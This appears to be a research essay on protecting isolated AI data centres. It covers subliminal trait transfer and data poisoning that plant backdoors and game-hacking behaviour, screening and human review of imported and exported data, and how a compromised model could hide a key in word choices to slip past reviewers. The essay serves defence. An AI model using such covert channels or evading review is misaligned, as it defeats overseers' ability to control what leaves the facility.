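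Training on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves raised the share of student models' answers that mentioned wolves from 8.9% to as much as 97.9%. The filter on those numbers was as strict as the grammar for the temperature sensor, and a reviewer would have found no mention of wolves in the data.

Schrodi and colleagues traced the effect to a few "divergence tokens", positions in the teacher's numbers where teachers with different traits would have picked different tokens. Hiding those positions from the student during training removes most of the effect, as *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) recounts. A guard would have difficulty doing the same because it would have to know which traits to compare. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) points out that existing prevention methods require knowing which trait is passing between the models.

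A narrower format doesn't necessarily help. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the student trained only on its own answers and another model's scores for them, yet it still acquired the other model's hidden trait. Ordinary prose can carry traits too. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), students trained on faithful paraphrases became 19.1 percentage points more likely to prefer dolphins when the text was unrelated to dolphins, and 18.1 points more likely when it contradicted the preference. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) found that poisoned training data can get past both keyword filters and a model that screens for hidden sentiment.

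*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested whether traits more worrying than a fondness for wolves could pass to student models trained on filtered data that had no apparent connection with those traits.

| Trait | Comparison | Student | What the student learned from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters correctly | 27.3% before training | 59.8% | Text of answers |
| Replying in French when the prompt contains a female name | 0.0% with male names | 23.5% | Numbers, with the teacher's probabilities |
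| Trying to cheat at chess by hacking the game | 10.9% before training | 58.3% | Numbers, with the teacher's probabilities |

The French replies are a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a certain trigger is present. The student learned both the trigger and the response from lists of numbers that contained no names or French.

In the last two experiments, the student received the teacher's text and, at each position, the probabilities of the teacher's 32 most likely tokens. In a further test, the teacher had learned to imitate a small, randomly generated neural network. A student that received the probabilities learned part of the skill, while one that received only the text did no better than always guessing the average. An operator can therefore weaken some transfers by letting only the text of answers cross the boundary. This will not stop all of them, since the letter-counting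 student learned from text alone.

The effect usually requires the teacher and student to share a base model. Cloud and colleagues, for instance, found no transfer of the owl preference from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. But *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites newer work in which traits passed between different models when the questions covered a broad range of subjects.

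Nief and colleagues regard the effect as fragile. It appeared when they trained a small adapter and disappeared when they trained all the model's weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes each conversation. In one case, a student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers under the prompt used in training, but in 12.9% without it. An attacker who doesn't know how the isolated site trains its models would find the effect hard to rely on. But a defender who tests with the wrong prompt could miss a trait that appears later.

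Mixing in other data does not reliably prevent the transfer either. Schrodi and colleagues nearly eliminated it by taking a quarter of the data from a teacher without the trait. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes that result, but in its own experiments, adding clean data to a fixed set of poisoned examples could strengthen their effect.

These experiments concern training. When a model only reads an imported document, its weights do not change, so prompt injection is the greater danger. For training data, recording where each item came from is a better defence than inspecting the content. The site can then refuse data written by models that share a base model with its own, or test the model that wrote the data for unwanted traits. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests both tracking the source and testing the source model. Neither measure works if an attacker can falsify the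 record, and much of the text on the internet has no reliable record of who or what wrote it.

The same transfer can also occur outward. If someone outside trains a model with the same base on the isolated model's answers, the outside model may acquire some of the isolated model's skills, even if the guard correctly approved every answer.

### RAND's design for running a finished model

A facility can avoid many of these difficulties by importing less. RAND's secure inference data centre, the August 2026 design that its researchers say operators could build now, runs models that are already trained. It therefore doesn't need a steady supply of training data, and its software can stay fixed.

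The design divides the data centre into strictly separated partitions and joins them with data diodes and formally verified protocols. A protocol specifies which messages one partition may send to another, and in what order. Verifying it can rule out classes of attack, such as a message that makes the receiving partition skip a check. The design aims to protect the confidentiality and integrity of the model's weights, its algorithms and the users' questions and answers against the most capable governments.

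Such a centre is usable only if answers can leave it. A verified protocol can ensure that an answer leaves only by the permitted route, in the permitted format and at the permitted time, but it cannot establish that the answer contains no secrets. A bandwidth cap can still protect the weights, but not any classified documents that users give the model.

Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, a RAND researcher's and a consultant's presentation from March 2026, about four months before the report, show how a design of this kind can come about. They started from the losses that a data centre must prevent, instead of from a list of threats. They then described each step in the centre's work, removed every step and feature that it could do without, and worked out how the remaining parts had to behave. This led to five decisions:

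- The service is intermittent, and its users tolerate delay.
- The software is fixed, and there is no networking.
- The equipment is custom-built for one purpose.
- Few physical items may enter.
- As few people as possible work on site.

These decisions make the system less convenient to use, but some of them remove channels completely. If users can wait, the centre can release all its answers at fixed hours, so the timing of a single answer reveals nothing. Keeping the software fixed prevents attackers from tampering with updates, but it also prevents the operator from repairing flaws quickly. Comer and Young concluded that adding controls to general-purpose equipment has limited potential, which agrees with the seL4 experience that small, specialised components are easier to prove correct.

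These limits suit the emergency and national-security uses RAND has in mind. A model that advises officials in an emergency can be useful for months without new software, but a team that changes its code every hour could not work in such a centre.

### The SL5 design for developing new models

The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues is mainly intended for an AI company close to automating its own research, so the protected network has to support writing code, running experiments and training new models. The expected attackers are comparable to a 1,000-person operation with a budget of up to $1 billion, several years to work and skills years ahead of published research.

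An air gap surrounds the whole development network, not only the computers that hold the weights. The network may cover several sites, with encrypted lines between them. Each line passes through at least two encryption devices from different suppliers, so a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. The Weight Enclaves run only tested and signed code. AI systems can write and run experimental code elsewhere on the network, in confined environments with no direct access to the weights. This lets research continue at a reasonable speed while the strictest rules, including the hardware cap on outbound data, apply to a much smaller part of the network.

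Data from outside first enter a staging area that is physically separate from the internal network. Automated detectors search the data for poisoned training data, prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards, and inputs crafted to cause errors. The screening covers text, code, images, audio, video and configuration files, because a model might read any of them. Data that pass the screening can move to the internal network, and the system quarantines the rest. Operators record which version of the detector screened each item, so they can rescan old data when detection improves.

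The draft describes human review at this stage in two ways. In the overview, all external data must wait for both automated detection and human review. The detailed control requires review only for data that the detectors have quarantined, for instance because it looked malicious or caused a processing error, and it lets the operator review only a sample of that data. Under this control, a document that the detectors do not quarantine can enter without anyone having read it.

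That difference matters because Thiergart and colleagues consider reliable detection an unsolved problem and the best current methods insufficient against sophisticated attackers. An earlier experiment described in *Homeopathic Learning* shows the consequences. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to give models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters a backdoor, however much clean data surrounded them.

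Suppose a site imports a million documents, 250 of them poisoned. Its detectors catch 90% of the poisoned documents and wrongly flag 1% of the harmless ones. They would quarantine about 10,200 documents, of which about one in 45 would be poisoned. The other 25 poisoned documents would be imported without review. To get 250 through, the attacker would have to plant 2,500. The 2,250 caught might alert the staff, but only if someone recognised the pattern among the false alarms.

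An attacker who can test documents against a similar detector beforehand would do much better than this, since the 90% figure would no longer apply. Having people review every document might not solve the problem either, because a person may notice a hidden instruction in a web page but cannot see a trait in a list of numbers. Provided that the separation holds, the staging area guarantees that everything reaching the internal network has been screened, but not that the screening is correct.

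The draft also classifies a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, as a kind of insider threat. It notes that many of the defences against foreign governments would help against such a model, but leaves measures specific to misaligned models to a later version. An operator who thinks the model itself is the most likely sender of hidden messages would need to add some of the earlier methods, such as replay verification.

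### Where each design keeps a person

RAND's researchers reduce the risk by limiting what the facility does so that its remaining connections are simple enough to verify, whereas Thiergart and colleagues allow a much wider range of activity and compensate with isolation, screening and staff.

| | RAND's secure inference data centre | SL5 development network |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Run a finished model | Develop, train and run new models |
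| Software | Fixed | Changes constantly, but only signed code runs near the weights |
| Main technical guarantee | Diodes and verified protocols between partitions | An air gap around the network and a hardware cap around the weights |
| Role of people | Restricted physical access | Review of quarantined data, joint approval of sensitive operations, transport of large files |
| Readiness | Possible with existing technology | Intended to be achievable by 2028 or 2029 |

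In RAND's design, people matter most before the centre opens, when they choose what to leave out and what to prove. Keeping them away from the running machines gives a dishonest insider fewer opportunities. SL5, by contrast, relies on people every day. Two authorised people must be present in the protected areas at all times, and operations on the weights need two approvals, at least one from a specially vetted custodian. People also carry any data too large for the capped link.

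A company could use both, developing a model on an SL5 network and then moving the finished weights to a centre like RAND's. The weights would be the most valuable file in either facility, but they would be far too large for the capped link, so someone would have to carry them by hand.

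## Human review and hand-carried media

Governments have written procedures for carrying a disk across a boundary. One of the most detailed public examples is in the US Defense Security Service's *Assessment and Authorization Process Manual* (2018), written for private companies that hold classified files. Newer rules have replaced that edition, but the Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for data transfers* (2026) still require the same main stages of review, approval, automatic checks and logging.

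### Taking a file out by hand

The US procedure has four roles. A requester asks for the transfer, and a subject-matter expert, who knows which facts about the project are classified, reviews the file. A trained transfer agent copies it, and an approver authorises the release. Suppose a researcher wants to send out a model's test report and a spreadsheet of results:

1. The requester gives a written reason why the work needs the transfer.
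2. The transfer agent puts both files in a new, empty folder, so that nothing else leaves with them, and converts them to one of five simple formats, such as plain text or JPEG. The spreadsheet has to become plain text.
3. The expert reads both files in full, including headers, comments, tracked changes and hidden text. The expert also considers whether the files reveal more together than separately.
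4. The agent scans a factory-fresh disk for malware, copies the files to it and makes it read-only.
5. The agent compares the copies with the originals and confirms that the disk holds nothing else.
6. The agent labels the disk and records what left, where it went and who took part.

Slides need to be reviewed before they are converted to an image, because conversion merges their layers and a reviewer can no longer remove what lies underneath. The expert works in the original program, ungroups all the objects on each slide, and steps through them one at a time. The expert must move anything invisible into view, recolour it or delete it. Programs cannot leave in executable form, so staff review the source code instead, and someone compiles it again on the other side.

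In Australia, a "trustworthy source", such as the chief information security officer or a delegate, must review and digitally sign every export from a Secret or Top Secret system. A later check confirms the signature and searches the text for keywords. The signature ties the approval to one exact file, so a compromised computer cannot get approval for a harmless report and then substitute a different one. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to AI agents. Each approval covers one exact action and gives the agent no lasting permission.

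Auditors can use the transfer log to look for misuse afterwards. Australian Signals Directorate rules require staff to verify the complete transfer logs of Secret and Top Secret systems at least monthly. The Defense Security Service's *DSS CTO 10 133 Guidance Checklist* covers documents taken from SIPRNet, the US military's Secret network. Its log includes each document's size and the serial number of the computer that wrote the disk. The size can help auditors spot suspicious files, such as a two-page report that takes up 40 megabytes.

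### Disks that make only one trip

For an inbound transfer, the US agent scans the disk on the outside computer and again on the isolated side, using a different company's scanner if possible. The agent then tries to write to the disk from the isolated computer. If the write succeeds, the disk takes on the higher classification because it may now hold secrets.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for media* (2026) strongly encourage organisations to transfer data on write-once media, such as a non-rewritable CD that the sender has finalised so that nobody can add data. Such a disc gives a courier part of a data diode's one-way guarantee. If an organisation uses rewritable media instead, the receiving computer needs a way to enforce read-only access, and staff must wipe the media after every transfer.

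Wiping a USB stick may not remove all its data, because the stick spreads its writes across many memory blocks and overwriting may miss some of them. In Australia, a stick that has held Secret data therefore keeps that classification even after wiping. Optical discs cannot be wiped, so staff have to destroy them.

### When two people are required

The US military tightened its rules on data transfer after Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst with authorised access to SIPRNet, copied hundreds of thousands of documents and gave them to WikiLeaks in 2010. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Agencies Boost Surveillance of Classified Networks* (2011), she was suspected of copying the files to a compact disc.

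By March 2011 the Defense Department had disabled copying on nearly 90% of its classified computers, as Cronk (2011) reported in *DOD Takes Steps to Secure Classified Data*. On the rest, new software reported every write as it happened. The department also introduced two-person handling for data transfers from classified to unclassified systems, according to Scientific American and International Business Times.

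A current inspection checklist for SIPRNet, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *Classified Reproduction* (2026), requires that writing to removable media be off by default and that an official approve each person who transfers data. The checklist does not mention a second person, so an inspector could pass a site where one approved employee does the copying alone. *Data Transfers* (2025), from New Zealand's GCSB, requires approval from a trusted source other than the originator in one case, when a keyword search flags text as restricted to New Zealanders.

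### What a person adds to a rule

Unlike a rule that searches for forbidden words, a human reviewer can consider what readers would learn from a document. For example, a report might mention that a test moved from March to May. This is harmless until a newspaper reports that a certain factory closed in March. Readers could then infer from the date that the parts came from that factory, even though the labels on the report haven't changed.

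The GCSB's *Data Import and Export* (2025) recognises this limit, since a collection of facts can have a higher classification than any one of them. Where software cannot determine the classification, a human trusted source should decide.

A person can also be held accountable for the decision. On the US form for transfer agents, a manager requests the appointment, the agent signs to accept responsibility, and a security officer certifies that the agent knows the classification rules. An agent who ignores those rules can lose the job or face prosecution.

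Governments differ on whether the approver has to be human. New Zealand defines trusted sources as designated personnel, while Australia's September 2026 rules allow "people and systems" that the chief information security officer has authorised. An Australian agency could therefore let software approve an export without a person judging the content, although the human users who perform transfers remain accountable for them.

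### Two spreadsheets with hidden data

On 8 August 2023, the Police Service of Northern Ireland answered a freedom-of-information request about how many officers and staff it had at each rank. The published spreadsheet also contained the surname, initials, rank or grade, workplace and department of all 9,483 of them. Staff had downloaded the personal data, made new worksheets from it, and later deleted the worksheets they could see. The original worksheet stayed in the file and was missed in quality checks. The file was online for more than two hours, and the police had to assume that violent republican groups had it. The UK's data protection regulator fined the service £750,000.

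A UK defence official had made a similar mistake in February 2022, emailing a spreadsheet outside government systems in the belief that it covered about 150 Afghans who had applied to move to Britain. The file contained hidden data on about 18,700 applicants, many of them at risk from the Taliban. The Ministry of Defence learned of the leak only in August 2023, when part of the list appeared on Facebook. The government later estimated that its secret relocation scheme for those affected would cost about £850 million.

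The people who handled these files looked only at what was on the screen. More care might have helped, but converting each spreadsheet to plain text would have been more reliable, because it works even if nobody suspects a hidden sheet. Ordinary spreadsheet programs export only the visible worksheet as plain text, and if a tool did export everything, a reviewer would see thousands of names in the output.

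### Malware that travels with the courier

Couriers have also brought malware into isolated networks. *Military Eases Thumb Drive, Flash Media Bans* (Garamone, 2010) reports that US Strategic Command banned USB sticks and other flash media in November 2008 after infected devices reached a number of Defense Department computers. emptywheel's *Operation Buckshot Yankee and WikiLeaks*, a blog post about a newspaper investigation, names the malware as Agent.btz and lists the top-secret network JWICS among the systems it infected. Manning's leak came after the ban, which did not prevent people from using CDs.

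Stuxnet, which researchers discovered in 2010, could cross to isolated computers on USB sticks. It exploited a Windows flaw that ran the attacker's code as soon as someone opened the folder on the stick and Windows displayed an icon. At Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, it changed the speed of centrifuges while showing the operators normal readings. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that it may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. Stuxnet did not need to send anything out to do this, so a ban on outbound transfers would not have prevented the damage.

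A more recent campaign used hand-carried USB sticks to move data both into and out of isolated computers. In October 2024, the security company ESET described how a group called GoldenJackal had attacked an embassy in Belarus and, between 2022 and 2024, a European government organisation. When someone inserted a USB stick into an infected internet-connected computer, malware copied itself to the stick, disguised as a folder. When a user opened the "folder" on an isolated computer, the malware ran and stored information about that machine in a hidden part of the stick. Once the stick was back in the first computer, the malware sent this information to the attackers and loaded new programs onto the stick for the next trip. Other tools in the set collected documents to steal.

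ESET had earlier studied 17 sets of malware built for air-gapped networks, and all of them used USB drives. A write-once disc would have kept GoldenJackal from carrying data back out, because the malware needed to write to the USB drive. It would not have stopped the infection, and malware scanners often miss new attacks.

### How accurate reviewers are

Little public data exists on how often reviewers of classified files miss a secret, but lawyers have studied a similar task. In 2010, Herbert Roitblat, Anne Kershaw and Patrick Oot had two teams review 5,000 documents that lawyers had already reviewed for relevance to a large legal case. The teams' decisions matched the original ones for about 76% and 72% of documents, and matched each other's for about 70%. Each team found only about half of the documents that the original reviewers had marked relevant.

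Government reviewers also disagree. In 2006, the US office that oversees classification audited 1,353 documents that agencies had withdrawn from public shelves at the National Archives. It judged that 64% clearly met the standard for secrecy, 24% clearly did not, and 12% were questionable. These mistakes kept harmless documents secret, but they suggest that the decision to release a document depends partly on who reviews it.

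Rare problems are especially easy to miss. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that volunteers searching pictures for a target missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Reading for secrets is a different task, but accuracy seems likely to fall in the same way, since a reviewer may go weeks without finding anything wrong.

Reviewers are more likely to miss a secret when they read only part of a document. The Defense Security Service's *Trusted Download*, an older version of the US procedure, describes printing a document and having an expert review it as the only "SAFE" method, but it allows the expert to read as little as 20% of a large document. If one page of a 100-page document contains a secret, an expert who reads 20 pages at random will miss it 80% of the time. The 2018 edition's procedure for files requires a review of all of them,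 not samples.

### Approval fatigue

People who supervise AI agents have a comparable task, because many agents ask permission before running a command or changing a file. Kravchenko and colleagues cite research suggesting that required approvals cause "approval fatigue", in which people stop considering each request. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of such requests. It had found in February that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%.

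The 93% figure does not measure how often people approve without checking. Most requests may have been harmless, in which case an attentive user would also have approved most of them. Anthropic also found that experienced users interrupted the agent more often, which suggests that some had switched from approving each step to watching for problems.

To better measure how often its reviewers miss secrets, an isolated site needs to hide known secrets in some of the reports they receive. The US Department of Homeland Security tested airport screeners in a similar way in 2015, when undercover testers tried to take mock weapons and explosives through checkpoints. The screeners missed them in 67 of 70 attempts, according to ABC News.

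Measuring a reviewer's miss rate with planted secrets requires a large test. A reviewer who catches 60 out of 60 could still have a true miss rate of about 5%. Showing a miss rate below 1% takes about 300 catches in a row. If the site plants a secret in only one of every 100 pages to keep the test realistic, the reviewer has to read about 30,000 pages.

### A day's reading against a minute's writing

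Adults read English non-fiction at about 240 words a minute on average, so a 500-word page takes roughly two minutes. A careful review takes longer, because the expert has to check names, dates and figures against the classification rules. At six minutes a page, one person can review 60 pages in a six-hour day of reading.

A model that produces 100 tokens a second writes about 4,500 words, or nine pages, a minute. The table compares several amounts of output with one reviewer's time. Its last row uses Rinberg's earlier estimate of 5 gigabytes of outbound data a week for about 20 researchers and their agents, counted entirely as text.

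| Output | Pages | Time for one reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| A short report | 2 | 12 minutes |
| One minute of a model's writing | 9 | 54 minutes |
| One hour | 540 | 9 working days |
| One day | 12,960 | 216 working days |
| One week for 20 researchers and their agents | 1.7 million | about 28,000 working days |

Reviewing all of the last row every week would take more than 5,500 full-time staff. Human review is practical for finished reports, but not for everything agents send while they work.

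### How much a careful reader can miss

Even a reviewer who makes no mistakes can let information through. If the reviewer would approve any of *N* versions of a document, the document can carry up to log₂ *N* hidden bits, as with a fixed set of replies. A page with 60 places where either of two words would do can carry 60 bits, so a compromised model could hide a 256-bit encryption key in a five-page report without the reviewer finding anything wrong with it.

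A stricter reviewer would help little. Rejecting 999 of every 1,000 versions would shorten the hidden message by only about 10 bits a page, and the key would still fit into six pages.

The reviewer's slow reading gives better protection because it limits how much hidden data can get out. If the reviewer reads 60 pages a day and the word choices on each page can carry 60 bits, 3,600 bits can leak per day, or about 0.04 bits a second. At that rate, a 30-kilobyte document would take 67 working days to leak, and a terabyte of weights would take millions of years. A human reader therefore limits leaks much more than the 1 kbit/s link in the earlier comparison, provided that the file contains nothing except the words the reviewer reads.

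### Ways to reduce the hidden message

Plain-text rules help meet that condition. They exclude fonts, comments and pictures, but a text file can still have an invisible space at the end of a line. The presence or absence of that space could encode one bit per line, or 50 bits on a 50-line page. A program can remove these spaces, along with any character that is not on a short list of allowed characters.

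Printing removes them too, although it can preserve other marks. In the 1990s, researchers at Bell Labs showed that moving lines of print up or down by a fraction of a millimetre could encode a message that survived photocopying. Retyping the page by hand removes both kinds of mark but leaves the model's choice of words intact. It takes about 12 minutes a page at 40 words a minute.

Paraphrasing disrupts messages hidden in the choice of words. The paraphraser should ideally be someone who has not seen the secrets and receives only text that an expert has approved, since that person has no secrets to add by accident or on purpose. The model can still hide information in its choice of content. If it has 20 true findings and reports five, it can choose and order them in 1,860,480 ways, which encodes almost 21 bits. Thirteen such reports could carry a key. Putting the findings in alphabetical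 order removes about seven of those bits, and having a person choose the findings removes the rest.

For routine results, a short form is safer than a paraphrase. A form with ten yes/no boxes carries at most ten bits, even if the reviewer is inattentive. New Zealand requires fewer checks for such data than for free text.

Releasing files only at fixed hours closes the timing channel. A week's delay can make a short-lived secret useless and gives staff time to withdraw a release if they find something odd in the log, though it does not reduce the number of bits in the file.

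A second reviewer helps most against ordinary mistakes. If each reviewer misses 20% of the secrets, and their misses are independent, only 4% get past both. But if half of each reviewer's misses are secrets that neither could recognise, about 11% get past both. A second reviewer helps even less against a message hidden in word choices. If the second reviewer rejects half of what the first would pass, *N* halves and the message loses only one bit.

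The reviewers also need to work separately. A reviewer who sees a colleague's signature before reading has a reason to read less carefully, so the second check may add little.

### Software that assists reviewers

Software can do some of the reading. In the legal experiment, Roitblat and colleagues also tested two computer systems, which matched the original lawyers' decisions on about 83% of documents, more often than either human team did. This does not prove that the systems were more accurate, because the original decisions also contained errors, but it shows that expert readers do not set an especially high standard.

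The US State Department tried machine learning for declassification between October 2022 and January 2023. It trained a model on human reviewers' decisions about diplomatic cables from 1995 and 1996, then tested it on cables from 1997. Officials reported that the model agreed with human reviewers on 97% to 99% of decisions and could cut manual work hours by more than 60%. People still checked quality and handled the cases the model could not settle.

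The value of 97% agreement depends on how many cables contain secrets. If 3% of them do, a program that releases everything agrees with a perfect reviewer 97% of the time and misses every secret. An operator needs to know what share of the secrets the software caught. The comparison also cannot show whether the model repeated mistakes in the human decisions it was trained on.

Old cables are an easier test than the output of a compromised model. The people who wrote the cables were not trying to deceive review software, which did not yet exist. A hostile model can write many versions of a report and send the one most likely to pass. If the review software is itself a language model, the report could also contain a prompt injection aimed at it.

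One sensible arrangement lets software block a release but not approve one. New Zealand's keyword search, for example, quarantines suspicious text until a person decides whether to release it. The software can then catch a tired reviewer's mistakes. It may also make reviewers less careful if they start to treat a clean scan as approval, so a site should test them with planted errors that the software is known to miss.

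### The case for and against requiring a person

The strongest reason to require human review is that someone has to decide what may leave, and no rule can fully express that decision for free text. A reviewer can refuse a report for a reason nobody foresaw. Having to sign gives the reviewer a personal reason to be careful, and requiring two people forces an attacker to recruit or deceive both. The slow pace also helps protect large secrets.

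One objection to relying on people is that their work comes with no proof. A diode's one-way guarantee doesn't vary over time, while a reviewer's miss rate can change with workload, mood and the number of harmless files that came before. Reviewers also need access to the secrets, so each additional one is another potential leaker, like Chelsea Manning. For inbound data, a courier with a reusable USB stick can be less safe than an inward diode alone, because the stick can also carry data back out.

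A legal requirement for human approval can also fail without anyone breaking it. If a site sends each reviewer 500 pages a day, the reviewer has about 43 seconds per page and can comply only by signing most of them unread. The log will still record that an authorised person approved every file. When a secret gets out, that person will take the blame, even though the site didn't give them enough time to do the review.
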